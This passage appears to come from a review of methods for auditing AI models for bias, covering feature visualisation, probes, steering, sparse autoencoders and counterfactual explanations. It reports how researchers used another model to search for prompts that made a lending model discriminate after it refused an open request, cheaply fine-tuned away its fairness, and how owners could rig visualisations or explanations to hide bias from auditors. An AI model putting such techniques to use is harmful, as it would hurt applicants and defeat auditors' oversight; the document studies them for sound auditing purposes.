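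People who saw visualisations chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no reference images. Over the 18 main questions, that is about 12 correct answers instead of 11. Other reference images helped about as much. Accuracy was 66% to 67% for people who saw photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

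Much of this accuracy may come from common sense about photographs. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. Neither rule uses any information about the unit. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the workers' scores, because the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better, with 69% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

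These averages cover large differences between units. People did very well on some, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but performed close to chance on many others. The patches were also all the same size and shape, so they couldn't always isolate what the unit responded to. An auditor looking for a few glaring faults might do better than these figures suggest, since she can ignore the units whose images make no sense. But the experiment gives her no reason to think synthetic images will separate cause from correlation better than ordinary photographs do.

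### What middling activations can reveal

The photographs that activate a unit most share a weakness with visualisations, because both show only an extreme of the unit's activation. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) showed how this can hide a bias. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position indicated the shape.

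The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then took six random images from the middle of the range, where scores for "square" are near zero. Three were not squares but were on the left, where most of the training squares had been. The other three were squares, one on the left and two elsewhere. A likely explanation is that a large, clear square gets a high score wherever it is, so position matters mainly when the evidence about shape is weak.

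Six images are only an illustration, and this level of bias had not reduced the network's accuracy on fair test images. But O'Mahony and colleagues saw the same pattern at levels that did reduce accuracy. They also retrained classifiers on middle-scoring photographs from CelebA and Waterbirds, which improved accuracy on groups that break the usual pairings, such as waterbirds on land.

A spurious feature is also most likely to change a decision in the middle of the range. An applicant whom a hiring model strongly favours may get an interview whatever their name is, but a small effect of the name could decide a borderline case. An auditor who looks only at the strongest examples would miss such cases.

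### Images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that nobody should have expected the images to prove anything. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and presented it as one tool among several. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree about how to use it. They recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise combining them with real examples. (They also showed that a model's owner can rig the images.)

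This defence fits the bird feeder case well, but it is weaker when the images suggest no hypothesis to test. Testing can rule out false leads, but it can't find a bias that no image led the auditor to suspect. A set of innocent-looking visualisations is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

Newer methods try to make the images easier to understand. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces in several layers have a similar distribution to those produced by real photographs. It does this instead of maximising the activation. To visualise a class, it uses random photographs of that class. To visualise a unit inside the network, it uses the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most, and gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

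The new images are much easier to recognise than those from MACO, an earlier method that maximises activation. CLIP identified the ImageNet class correctly in 67% of the new images made from a standard network, compared with 13% of MACO's images and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also described the new images more accurately.

But a recognisable picture of a class may not show what the network uses to identify it. If every training photograph of a cow includes grass, an image that matches those photographs will probably include grass too, whether or not the network relies on it. A good score on the processing-path check would also be less informative for this method, because the method optimises its images partly to resemble photographs inside the network.

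Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to relying on a single best image, which may be very unlike anything the network normally sees. They use an image generator to draw samples in which each image x has a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is its activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. If β is 0, the samples are ordinary images, and raising it gradually shifts them towards images that activate the network more.

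The researchers applied this to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. For one feature, samples with low activations showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court. Samples with high activations always showed a tennis ball, often without the court. Someone who saw only the high-activation samples would have called it a tennis ball feature and missed its response to the court-like setting.

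Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated how clearly the sets for 100 features showed a shared concept. The new method averaged about 2.9 out of 4, compared with about 2 for MACO. But the raters disagreed widely, and they judged how clear the concept was, not whether it was correct. The choice of generator also matters, because image quality fell when the researchers used one trained only on faces. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

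Researchers still have no agreed way to tell which method is best. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures of how interpretable such features are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that was based on predicting activations and that the researchers had checked in a user study.

Predicting which images will activate a feature is at least close to what an auditor needs to do. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.6 Terra various kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each dataset and chose pairs of photographs that the network represented similarly overall. Some of the evidence was edited images. To make these, they raised or lowered the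 feature in the network's representation of a real photograph and turned the result back into a picture. The table shows the accuracy for features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
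| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images slightly improved the predictions on the bird dataset, where two features may respond to the same patch of feathers but one depends on whether a pattern is present and the other on how dense it is. On ImageNet, they made the predictions worse. Adding photographs that barely activated the feature helped more than adding edited images on both datasets, and an auditor who already has a collection of photographs can find those without generating any images.

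## Concept directions: finding and editing group information inside a model

With feature visualisation, an auditor picks a unit and tries to work out what it detects. If she is already worried about race or sex, she can search the activations for that concept instead. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, which marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the points for men's job applications tend to lie on one side and the points for women's on the other, the line from one side to the other is a concept direction.

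Finding such a direction shows only that the model holds information about the group. The auditor needs a stronger test to show that changing this information would change the output, and a still stronger one to show that it changes real decisions. All of these tests require white-box access.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. The auditor runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the groups. She then tests the probe on held-out examples. The model's own weights don't change. Banerjee and colleagues used a probe to recover patients' race from a network trained to detect disease.

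A probe has thousands of numbers to choose from, so it can find patterns that mean nothing. To check for this, researchers also train a probe on shuffled labels. That probe should do no better than guessing. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for three language models. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the text makes clear that the grandson is the one struggling. The researchers added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one (the grandfather), and trained probes to tell which they had added. At the best layer, the probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With shuffled labels, they scored about 0.5.

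The researchers also estimated how much each layer influenced the model's answers. Probes worked best around the middle of the network, but influence peaked at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the network's depth later. The late peak isn't surprising, because layers next to the output affect it more directly. But the gap means that the layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to look for the cause of a biased answer.

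A neuron can also be very active without having much influence. Hu, Li and Gao (*Tracing the Latent Threads*, 2026) asked language models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers used probes to find neurons associated with explicit words, such as "Asian", or with indirect cues, such as the names of Asian countries. The neurons for indirect cues were more active, but setting the neurons for explicit words to strongly negative values corrected more of the errors.

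### TCAV: would the output respond?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a model's output is sensitive to a concept. The standard example tests whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The auditor collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

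For each zebra photograph x, she then calculates how the zebra logit would change if the activations moved very slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit, and ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. If a layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a v of (0.6, 0.8), S would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

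Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and use a t-test to check that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. To study sex, an auditor could train the classifier to separate pictures of women from pictures of men, which gives a direction for the difference between them.

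The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. If "female" lowered a hiring model's logit by a trivial amount for every applicant, the score would be 0, the same as if it lowered the logit enough to reject them all. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account. The direction may also capture more than its name suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, so testing that direction would partly test for business suits. The score also relies on gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change, but a decision may flip only after a large one.

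### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

To find out whether group information affects decisions, an auditor can change it and run the model again. The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. If r₊ and r₋ are the two averages, then

d = r₊ − r₋
u = d / |d|

where |d| is the length of d, so u has the same direction and a length of 1. The next step is to find the midpoint between the groups along u, and shift each new list of activations v until it sits there:

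b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)
v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (8, 9) for one group and (2, 1) for the other. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' averages lie at 12 and 2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 7. An applicant with activations of (9, 7) lies at 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 11, which is 4 past the midpoint. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (6.6, 3.8), which lies at 7. After the edit, every applicant has the same value along u, but they differ as much as before in the direction at right angles to it.

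Karvonen and Marks used this edit on the hiring gaps that appeared when they added company details to their prompts. They took directions for race and sex from short scenarios written by a language model and unrelated to the résumés in their test. Before scaling d to a length of 1, they divided each of its entries by that activation's standard deviation, which did less damage to some models. They then edited four open-weight models at every layer and every word. In all the settings they tried, the gaps fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

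The gaps nearly disappeared when the researchers changed only the activations along two directions and kept the résumés, prompts and weights the same. This is good evidence that those activations helped cause the gaps. The researchers hadn't fitted the directions to the résumés, so the result can't be due to overfitting to those cases. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, a cue that the synthetic prompts didn't use. An earlier attempt by other researchers, which Karvonen and Marks cite, had cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

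The edits don't seem to have closed the gaps by making the models worse at telling applicants apart. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, the last of which is a substantial loss. A cruder edit, which set the value along each direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example above, zero lies outside the range between the two group averages, so that edit would give every applicant an unusual value.

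Like a test that swaps names, the edit can't separate race from class. It uses a direction computed as a difference of averages, which includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far need the auditor to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind Zhou and colleagues' tennis ball feature, can suggest concepts she hasn't thought of. It rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

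h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature for the current input. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h accurately while using few features at once. It may have 16,000 features or more, of which perhaps 50 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, which people can name by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor can test a feature's influence by setting its strength to zero, which removes that direction from the sum.

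Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B this way while keeping its ability to recognise groups. They had the model match names with a race or sex, a task with right answers, and match occupations with a race or sex, where they counted any departure from an even spread as bias. They then removed the 100 features in each layer that ranked highest on one of several measures of importance.

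Removing the features that most influenced the model's answers about the race of names cut racial stereotyping of occupations by 34%, and accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. The equivalent change for sex cut stereotyping by 6% and slightly improved accuracy. When the researchers instead removed the features whose activity correlated with racial labels for occupations, accuracy on names fell by 14.5% with little reduction in bias.

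The pattern reversed for education. The researchers asked the model what level of education each occupation requires and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Removing correlated features reduced the error by 31%, whereas removing the most influential features increased it by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for nearly every occupation. Even for race, the average hid differences between occupations. Stereotyping fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

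The influential features mostly responded to formal, technical or academic language, not explicit mentions of any group. An auditor who searched a list of feature names for "race" would have missed them. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also removed individual features that seemed related to stereotypes, which sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

### Equal approvals, unequal activations

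Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used most of these tools on Google's Gemma-3-12B, whose decisions looked fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications matched on credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One application in each pair had one of 15 typically white names, and the other had one of 15 typically Black names. The model had to answer "A" to approve an application or "B" to deny it.

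The model approved more applicants with high credit scores, so it was evidently using the information in the applications. It approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the white name, and in 10 it approved only the one with the Black name (McNemar's test, p = 0.83). Because the decisions differed in so few pairs, a gap of even one percentage point is also unlikely, at least for this prompt. The model's confidence in its decisions didn't differ by race either.

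The researchers then subtracted the average activations for white names from those for Black names at each layer. The length of this difference rose from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. Activations in Gemma-3 models are unusually large, and the difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical application's activations at both layers where the researchers compared the two, including the layer where the difference peaked.

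To see whether the difference could affect decisions, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × difference

A positive α pushes an application towards the Black average, and a negative α towards the white average. The test used sizes of α from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names.

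| Applicants | Original decision | Pushed towards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | Approved | Black average | Nearly all denied at the highest strength |
| Black names | Approved | White average | Little change |
| White names | Denied | Black average | Little change |
| Black names | Denied | White average | Little change |

The large effect appeared only when they steered layers 18 to 24 out of 48. Steering approved Black applicants towards the white average rarely led to a denial, so the effect can't simply be that any strong steering makes the model deny applicants. The results also don't fit a simple penalty for Black names. If the model had a latent penalty of this kind, steering rejected Black applicants towards the white average should have got more of them approved.

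Steering the later layers did little, although the difference was largest there. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At a strength of 10, this reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the later layers still carry information that could affect a decision, but that the model has learned not to use it. As a control, they steered with differences between names of the same race, which reversed far fewer approvals.

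Differences in vector length weaken both comparisons. The difference from layer 46 was much longer than the one from layer 24, and the same-race differences were much shorter. The researchers don't mention rescaling them, so multiplying each by the same α would have steered the model much harder with the layer 46 difference and more gently with the same-race differences. Steering with vectors of equal length would be a better test.

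They also searched for prompts that would make the model discriminate. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, proposed and refined instructions meant to lower approvals for Black names without changing those for white names. The table shows the best prompt from each of four searches, tested on 500 new pairs.

| What the prompt told the model to do | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
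| Favour applicants whose name and region resemble those of successful past borrowers | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Judge whether the name and location fit the area's established homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Favour careers and homes that match the bank's most stable past customers | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Look harder for risk in any application that seems unusual | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the prompts mentions race, and the model refused when the researchers openly asked it to reject Black applicants. But the two prompts with by far the largest gaps included an instruction to consider names. The other prompts are more worrying in one respect, because a careless lender might write similar ones.

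The researchers could also make the model discriminate by training 5,888 of its roughly 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs, for less than a dollar. This shows how cheaply someone could undo the model's fair behaviour. The result is weaker evidence of a hidden bias, because they trained the model specifically to reject Black names, and a model that can tell two sets of names apart can probably learn to reject either.

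Finally, they used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for features that represent race. They ranked the features by how much their strength differed between Black and white names, after accounting for the other details in the application. None of the top features had an obvious connection to race. The researchers suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that 16,000 features were too few to isolate it. The first explanation fits Hu and colleagues' finding that other models spread racial cues over many neurons that also responded to geography, language and culture. An auditor who finds no features clearly connected to race therefore has poor evidence that the model holds no information about it.

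Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also made equal decisions while the difference between groups grew from layer to layer. In Qwen, steering worked best on applicants with Black names, the opposite of the result in Gemma. In Llama, steering mostly made the output incoherent.

### What steering can do and what the model does

Swapping a white name for a Black one moves the activations by one multiple of the difference, on average. Tripathy and Buckmann added at least five multiples, and the nearly complete reversal took 40. A push that large might make a model respond in ways that no real application would trigger.

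Che and Li (2026) showed in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that this can happen. They examined a published autoencoder feature in the small model Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names a person or thing the model doesn't know. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, which on its own would suggest that the feature controls this behavior. When they instead set the feature near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Only values beyond any they had seen in ordinary use had a clear effect.

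They propose tests that use only feature values that occur naturally. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown people and 20% of questions about known people, a difference of 40 points. To test "installation", the researcher copies the feature's value from a question about an unknown person into a matching question about a known one. If the model now declines 24% of the questions about known people, the edit has reproduced 4 of the 40 points, a score of 0.1. Copying values the other way tests "removal". If the model now declines 30% of the questions about unknown people, the edit has removed 30 of the 40 points, a score of 0.75. In a third test, "rescue", the researcher disrupts an earlier layer, restores the feature's normal value later in the model, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

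| What the researchers tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for singular and plural, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| The published feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |

The grammar features passed every test, so the tests can detect a feature that a model uses. The Llama direction could produce the behaviour almost by itself, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. A model may therefore use a feature even when the feature has a low removal score.

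None of these experiments involved race, but the distinction applies to audits. Karvonen and Marks's edit resembles a removal test because it moves each applicant to a point between the two groups' averages. It eliminated more than three quarters of an 11% gap, which is evidence that the models were using the information. The lending study is evidence only that someone could use the information to control the model. Che and Li run their tests only where behaviour clearly differs between the two kinds of input, and approval rates in the lending study did not clearly differ.

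### Finding or risk?

Tripathy and Buckmann found no bias in the model's decisions when they used their ordinary prompt. They still argue that equal outputs aren't enough to call a model safe, and that auditors should also test its internal representations.

The best argument for their view is that a model that ignores information about race might start using it when a lender rewrites the prompt, which can't happen if the model has discarded that information. Their own prompt listed only a few facts about the applicant, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks studied appeared only with richer prompts.

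Hu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that such representations are "not inherently problematic", and that bias comes from how a model uses them. A model that couldn't associate names with groups would be worse at some legitimate tasks, such as recognising minority names in translation, an example Shan and Mueller mention. Almost any capable language model will hold this information, so an audit that treated its presence as a fault would fail nearly every model and would not help anyone choose between them.

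It seems more useful to treat a latent association as a risk and ask what would make it affect the output. The prompt search tests this better than steering because a lender could actually instruct the model to look harder at unusual applications, whereas an applicant can't add 40 multiples of a vector to layer 20. If a plausible prompt produces a gap, the auditor has found bias in the model as used with that prompt and can measure it with an ordinary counterfactual test.

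### Do auditors need inside access?

This bears on a dispute about what companies should have to show auditors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. According to Cen and Alur's summary of their objections, auditors limited to queries find it hard to understand a system's behaviour as a whole and can't study its components separately. Simple black-box tests can give misleading results, query-based explanation methods have their own limits, and a failed test doesn't show the company how to fix the problem.

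Cen and Alur accept much of this but originally called black-box access "often sufficient". They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas white-box access would also let the inspector examine every part. A crash test shows how the finished product behaves, and the same test works on any design. Black-box access also gives companies less reason to fear for their trade secrets. Inspecting what went into a model can be less conclusive, because the same training data can produce models that behave quite differently. In the later version of their paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they accept that black-box access won't be enough in every context, though they still consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary.

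The hiring and lending studies partly support both sides. Karvonen and Marks found their gaps with queries alone, by writing more realistic prompts, so a better black-box test may be enough to correct a misleading one. But they needed the activations to close the gaps, which supports the point about remedies. In the lending study, the researchers used inside access to find a difference between groups that did not show in the decisions, but they couldn't trace it to any feature they could name. The most practical evidence of danger came from the prompt search, which used the model's probability of approving each applicant, not its activations. A company could disclose those probabilities without revealing the model's weights.

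Cen and Alur therefore have the stronger argument on whether a model treats groups differently. Goyal and colleagues' experiments, in which extra queries helped more than inner layers, are consistent with this. When an auditor wants to know why a gap exists or whether a proposed repair works, Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require the companies selling these models to run steering tests and show that the results are acceptable. This would keep the weights private, but the company would choose the names, the layers and the steering strength. In the lending study, steering barely worked outside a few layers.

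## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the auditor specifies a different decision, such as approval for a rejected loan applicant, and a program searches for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. The result might read, "If your income had been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan." In a counterfactual test, by contrast, the auditor chooses an attribute to change and checks whether the decision changes, so she needs to know in advance which attribute to suspect.

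### The search

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, define the search as finding the input x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the original input, h is the model's decision, and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs.

The lender that scores applicants by 0.4 × postcode + 0.6 × income approves scores of 0.5 or more. An applicant who lives outside the favoured area (postcode 0) and has an income of 0.5 scores 0.3. She would get the loan if her postcode changed to 1 or her income rose by 0.33. The income change is smaller, so an explanation that reports the smallest change mentions only income. The same would happen for every rejected applicant, because nobody needs an income rise of more than 0.83, while a change of postcode always counts as 1. These explanations would all be true, but none would mention postcode, the input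 that causes the gap between the two groups.

A different distance measure could give a different answer. For example, if the program counted how many inputs changed, a change in postcode would count the same as a change in income.

### Counting explanations by group

*PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) avoids this problem by changing one attribute at a time. For each person who received an unfavourable decision, it tries a range of common values for each attribute and records whether the decision changes.

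If the model uses a protected attribute, the program can first run a counterfactual test by changing only that attribute. In data on young offenders in Catalonia, a model predicted that 28 foreigners would reoffend. Changing "foreigner" to "local" reversed the prediction for seven of them, while changing "local" to "foreigner" never reversed a prediction that a local would reoffend.

To look for proxies, Goethals and colleagues train the model without the protected attribute and calculate a score for each remaining attribute j:

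PreCoF(j) = share of rejected people in the protected group whom changing j alone would help − the same share for everyone else

If a different height would have got every rejected woman hired but only 10% of rejected men, the difference for height is 90 percentage points. Someone still has to judge whether the employer has a good reason to use height, as it might when hiring firefighters but probably not when hiring chief executives.

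PreCoF can find the proxy in the lending example if incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Changing postcode alone would then get 76% of rejected applicants in group B approved and 44% in group A, so postcode scores 32 points. Changing income would get everyone in both groups approved, so income scores zero. But if every applicant has an income of 0.5, all the rejected applicants live outside the favoured area, and changing postcode would get all of them approved. Postcode then scores zero, despite the large gap in approval rates. PreCoF compares only rejected people, so an auditor should also compare approval rates.

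Removing a protected attribute can widen the gap between groups, as one of the real datasets shows. The model predicted whether school pupils would get above-average grades. Three boys would have got a better prediction as girls, and no girl would have got one as a boy. Boys still received favourable predictions more often, and removing sex from the model increased the gap from 4 percentage points to 11.5. PreCoF identified the pupil's school as a factor. Girls had higher grades on average, but more of them attended the school with lower grades, and the model could no longer use sex to offset this. Removing school as well reduced the gap to 6.6 points.

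Because PreCoF changes only one attribute at a time, it can miss people whom the model rejects by a wide margin. In the COMPAS data, every attribute appeared more often in the explanations for defendants who were not African American, because those with unfavourable predictions were closer to the cut-off on average, so a single change was more often enough. Other methods compare how large a change each group needs, which *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) calls the "burden". This comparison could show, for example, that rejected women typically need a much larger rise in income than rejected men.

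### Whether the changed applicant looks like someone else

An auditor can also check whether the changes that would get an applicant approved make the applicant look like a member of another group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Anna, whose bank refuses her a loan without knowing her sex. A program adjusts details such as her income, the length of her job contract and her regular transactions until the bank's model approves her. A second classifier, trained to guess sex from the same details, labels the original Anna as female and the approved version as male.

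The researchers generate several approved versions of each rejected applicant and calculate the share that the second classifier assigns to a different group from the applicant's. They call each change of group a "counterfactual flip". They treat a large difference between the average shares for rejected women and rejected men as a sign of bias.

Anna's case does not prove bias, although they say it does. If men in the data earn more, raising anyone's income makes the second classifier more likely to classify them as male. The flip shows that the changes needed for approval move an applicant towards the typical male profile, which could happen in a model based only on ability to repay. It is still a useful warning, which a search for individual proxies might miss if many small changes together reveal a person's sex.

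### Advice for applicants can hide bias

Most programs for finding counterfactual explanations serve a different purpose. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that well-known ones focus on "recourse", or telling people how to get a different outcome. Developers often restrict such programs to changes that a person could make and that result in a realistic applicant.

These limits make sense for an applicant, who can't act on advice to change her race, but they can remove the evidence an auditor needs. *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* gives the example "Change your native language to English". Nobody can follow this advice, but it shows that the model penalises people for their first language. Requiring realistic applicants can have the same effect. If all the men in a hiring dataset are tall and all the women are short, a tall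 woman counts as unrealistic, so no woman will receive the explanation that being taller would have changed the decision. However, without the limits, an explanation may rely on the model's response to a very unlikely person, which is weaker evidence, as in a counterfactual test.

Many different changes may reverse the same decision, so a model's owner could also report whichever looks most innocent. PreCoF makes this harder because it tries every attribute instead of stopping at the first change that works.

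### One explanation in place of hundreds of queries

Yadav and colleagues asked how much explanations could speed up an audit. In their set-up, the auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who returns each decision with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether any two inputs that differ only in a particular feature get different decisions. Without explanations, she could test random pairs of such inputs. If 1% of these pairs got different decisions, she would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one that did.

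For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off, a single counterfactual explanation is enough to show the inputs' relative weights. The boundary between approval and rejection is flat, so the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle. Along that route, each input changes in proportion to its weight, and an input with a weight of zero doesn't change.

If postcode can take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest change that brings the rejected applicant with a score of 0.3 to the decision boundary raises her postcode by 0.15 and her income by 0.23, and leaves race unchanged. The two increases are in the same ratio as the weights, 0.4 to 0.6. The auditor learns from this one counterfactual that the model uses postcode and income but not race.

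The proof holds only if the search can consider impossible inputs, such as a postcode of 0.15. When postcode had to be 0 or 1, the explanation for the same applicant mentioned only income. The result also doesn't extend to neural networks in general, because the direction of the shortest route to a curved boundary depends on the starting point.

Other explanations saved fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, where the owner reveals the sequence of yes-or-no checks that led to each decision. For one tree trained on income data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to find that sex mattered, compared with 248 when it tested at random.

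All these reductions in queries depend on the owner answering honestly and finding the nearest input, which would take the auditor many queries. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcode could give the income-only explanation, which reverses the decision but is 0.33 away from the applicant, while the nearest input is 0.28 away. To catch this, the auditor can query random points less than 0.33 away and see whether the lender approves any. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this check can be very demanding for some kinds of model, and they suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party because no query can reveal that the owner is answering every query from a different model.

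### Editing images until the answer changes

The same search works badly on image pixels, because the smallest change that changes a classifier's decision is often an adversarial one that people can't see. Researchers therefore use an image generator to limit the search to realistic pictures.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, did this for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps. The researchers trained a generator for each classifier to take a photograph and a target score and produce an altered photograph. The training rewarded it for meeting three conditions:

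- The classifier gives the altered photograph roughly the target score.
- A second network can't tell the altered photograph from a real one.
- Sending the altered photograph back through the generator with the original score roughly restores the original.

The researchers made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking the generator's usual distortions for something the classifier uses. For each classifier, two dermatologists then listed the differences within pairs made from 192 photographs, without knowing which version was which.

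For all five classifiers, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. In ordinary photographs, as opposed to those taken through a dermatologist's magnifying device, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it was consistently associated with a prediction of "malignant". This association was clearest for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. Heat maps would probably have missed many of these features, including changes in overall colour.

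DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one finding with a counterfactual test. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and recorded the classifiers' scores. One classifier scored pinker images as more benign and another scored them as more malignant, which matched the pattern in the generated pairs. They couldn't test most of the other features this way, because they had no tool that would change one without affecting the rest.

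The finding about darker skin therefore suggests bias by skin tone but does not prove it. The generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, and the researchers could not tell which the classifiers responded to. They consider either possibility worrying, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin.

Newer work often uses diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. A program can add noise to a photograph, then remove it while steering the result towards the classifier's other answer. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) have a person or another model check whether the feature that should matter has changed. If a classifier meant to recognise blond hair changes its answer when the edit turns a blond woman into a blond man, it has relied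 on sex. The researchers add such pictures to the training data with the correct label and retrain the classifier.

### What the generator adds

A generator also learns patterns from its training photographs. If few of the men in them are blond, it may make a face look more feminine whenever it makes the hair blond, even if the classifier does not use sex. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images, or a quirk of the search. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts could not distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but even an edit that looks natural can include changes that do not affect the classifier's output.

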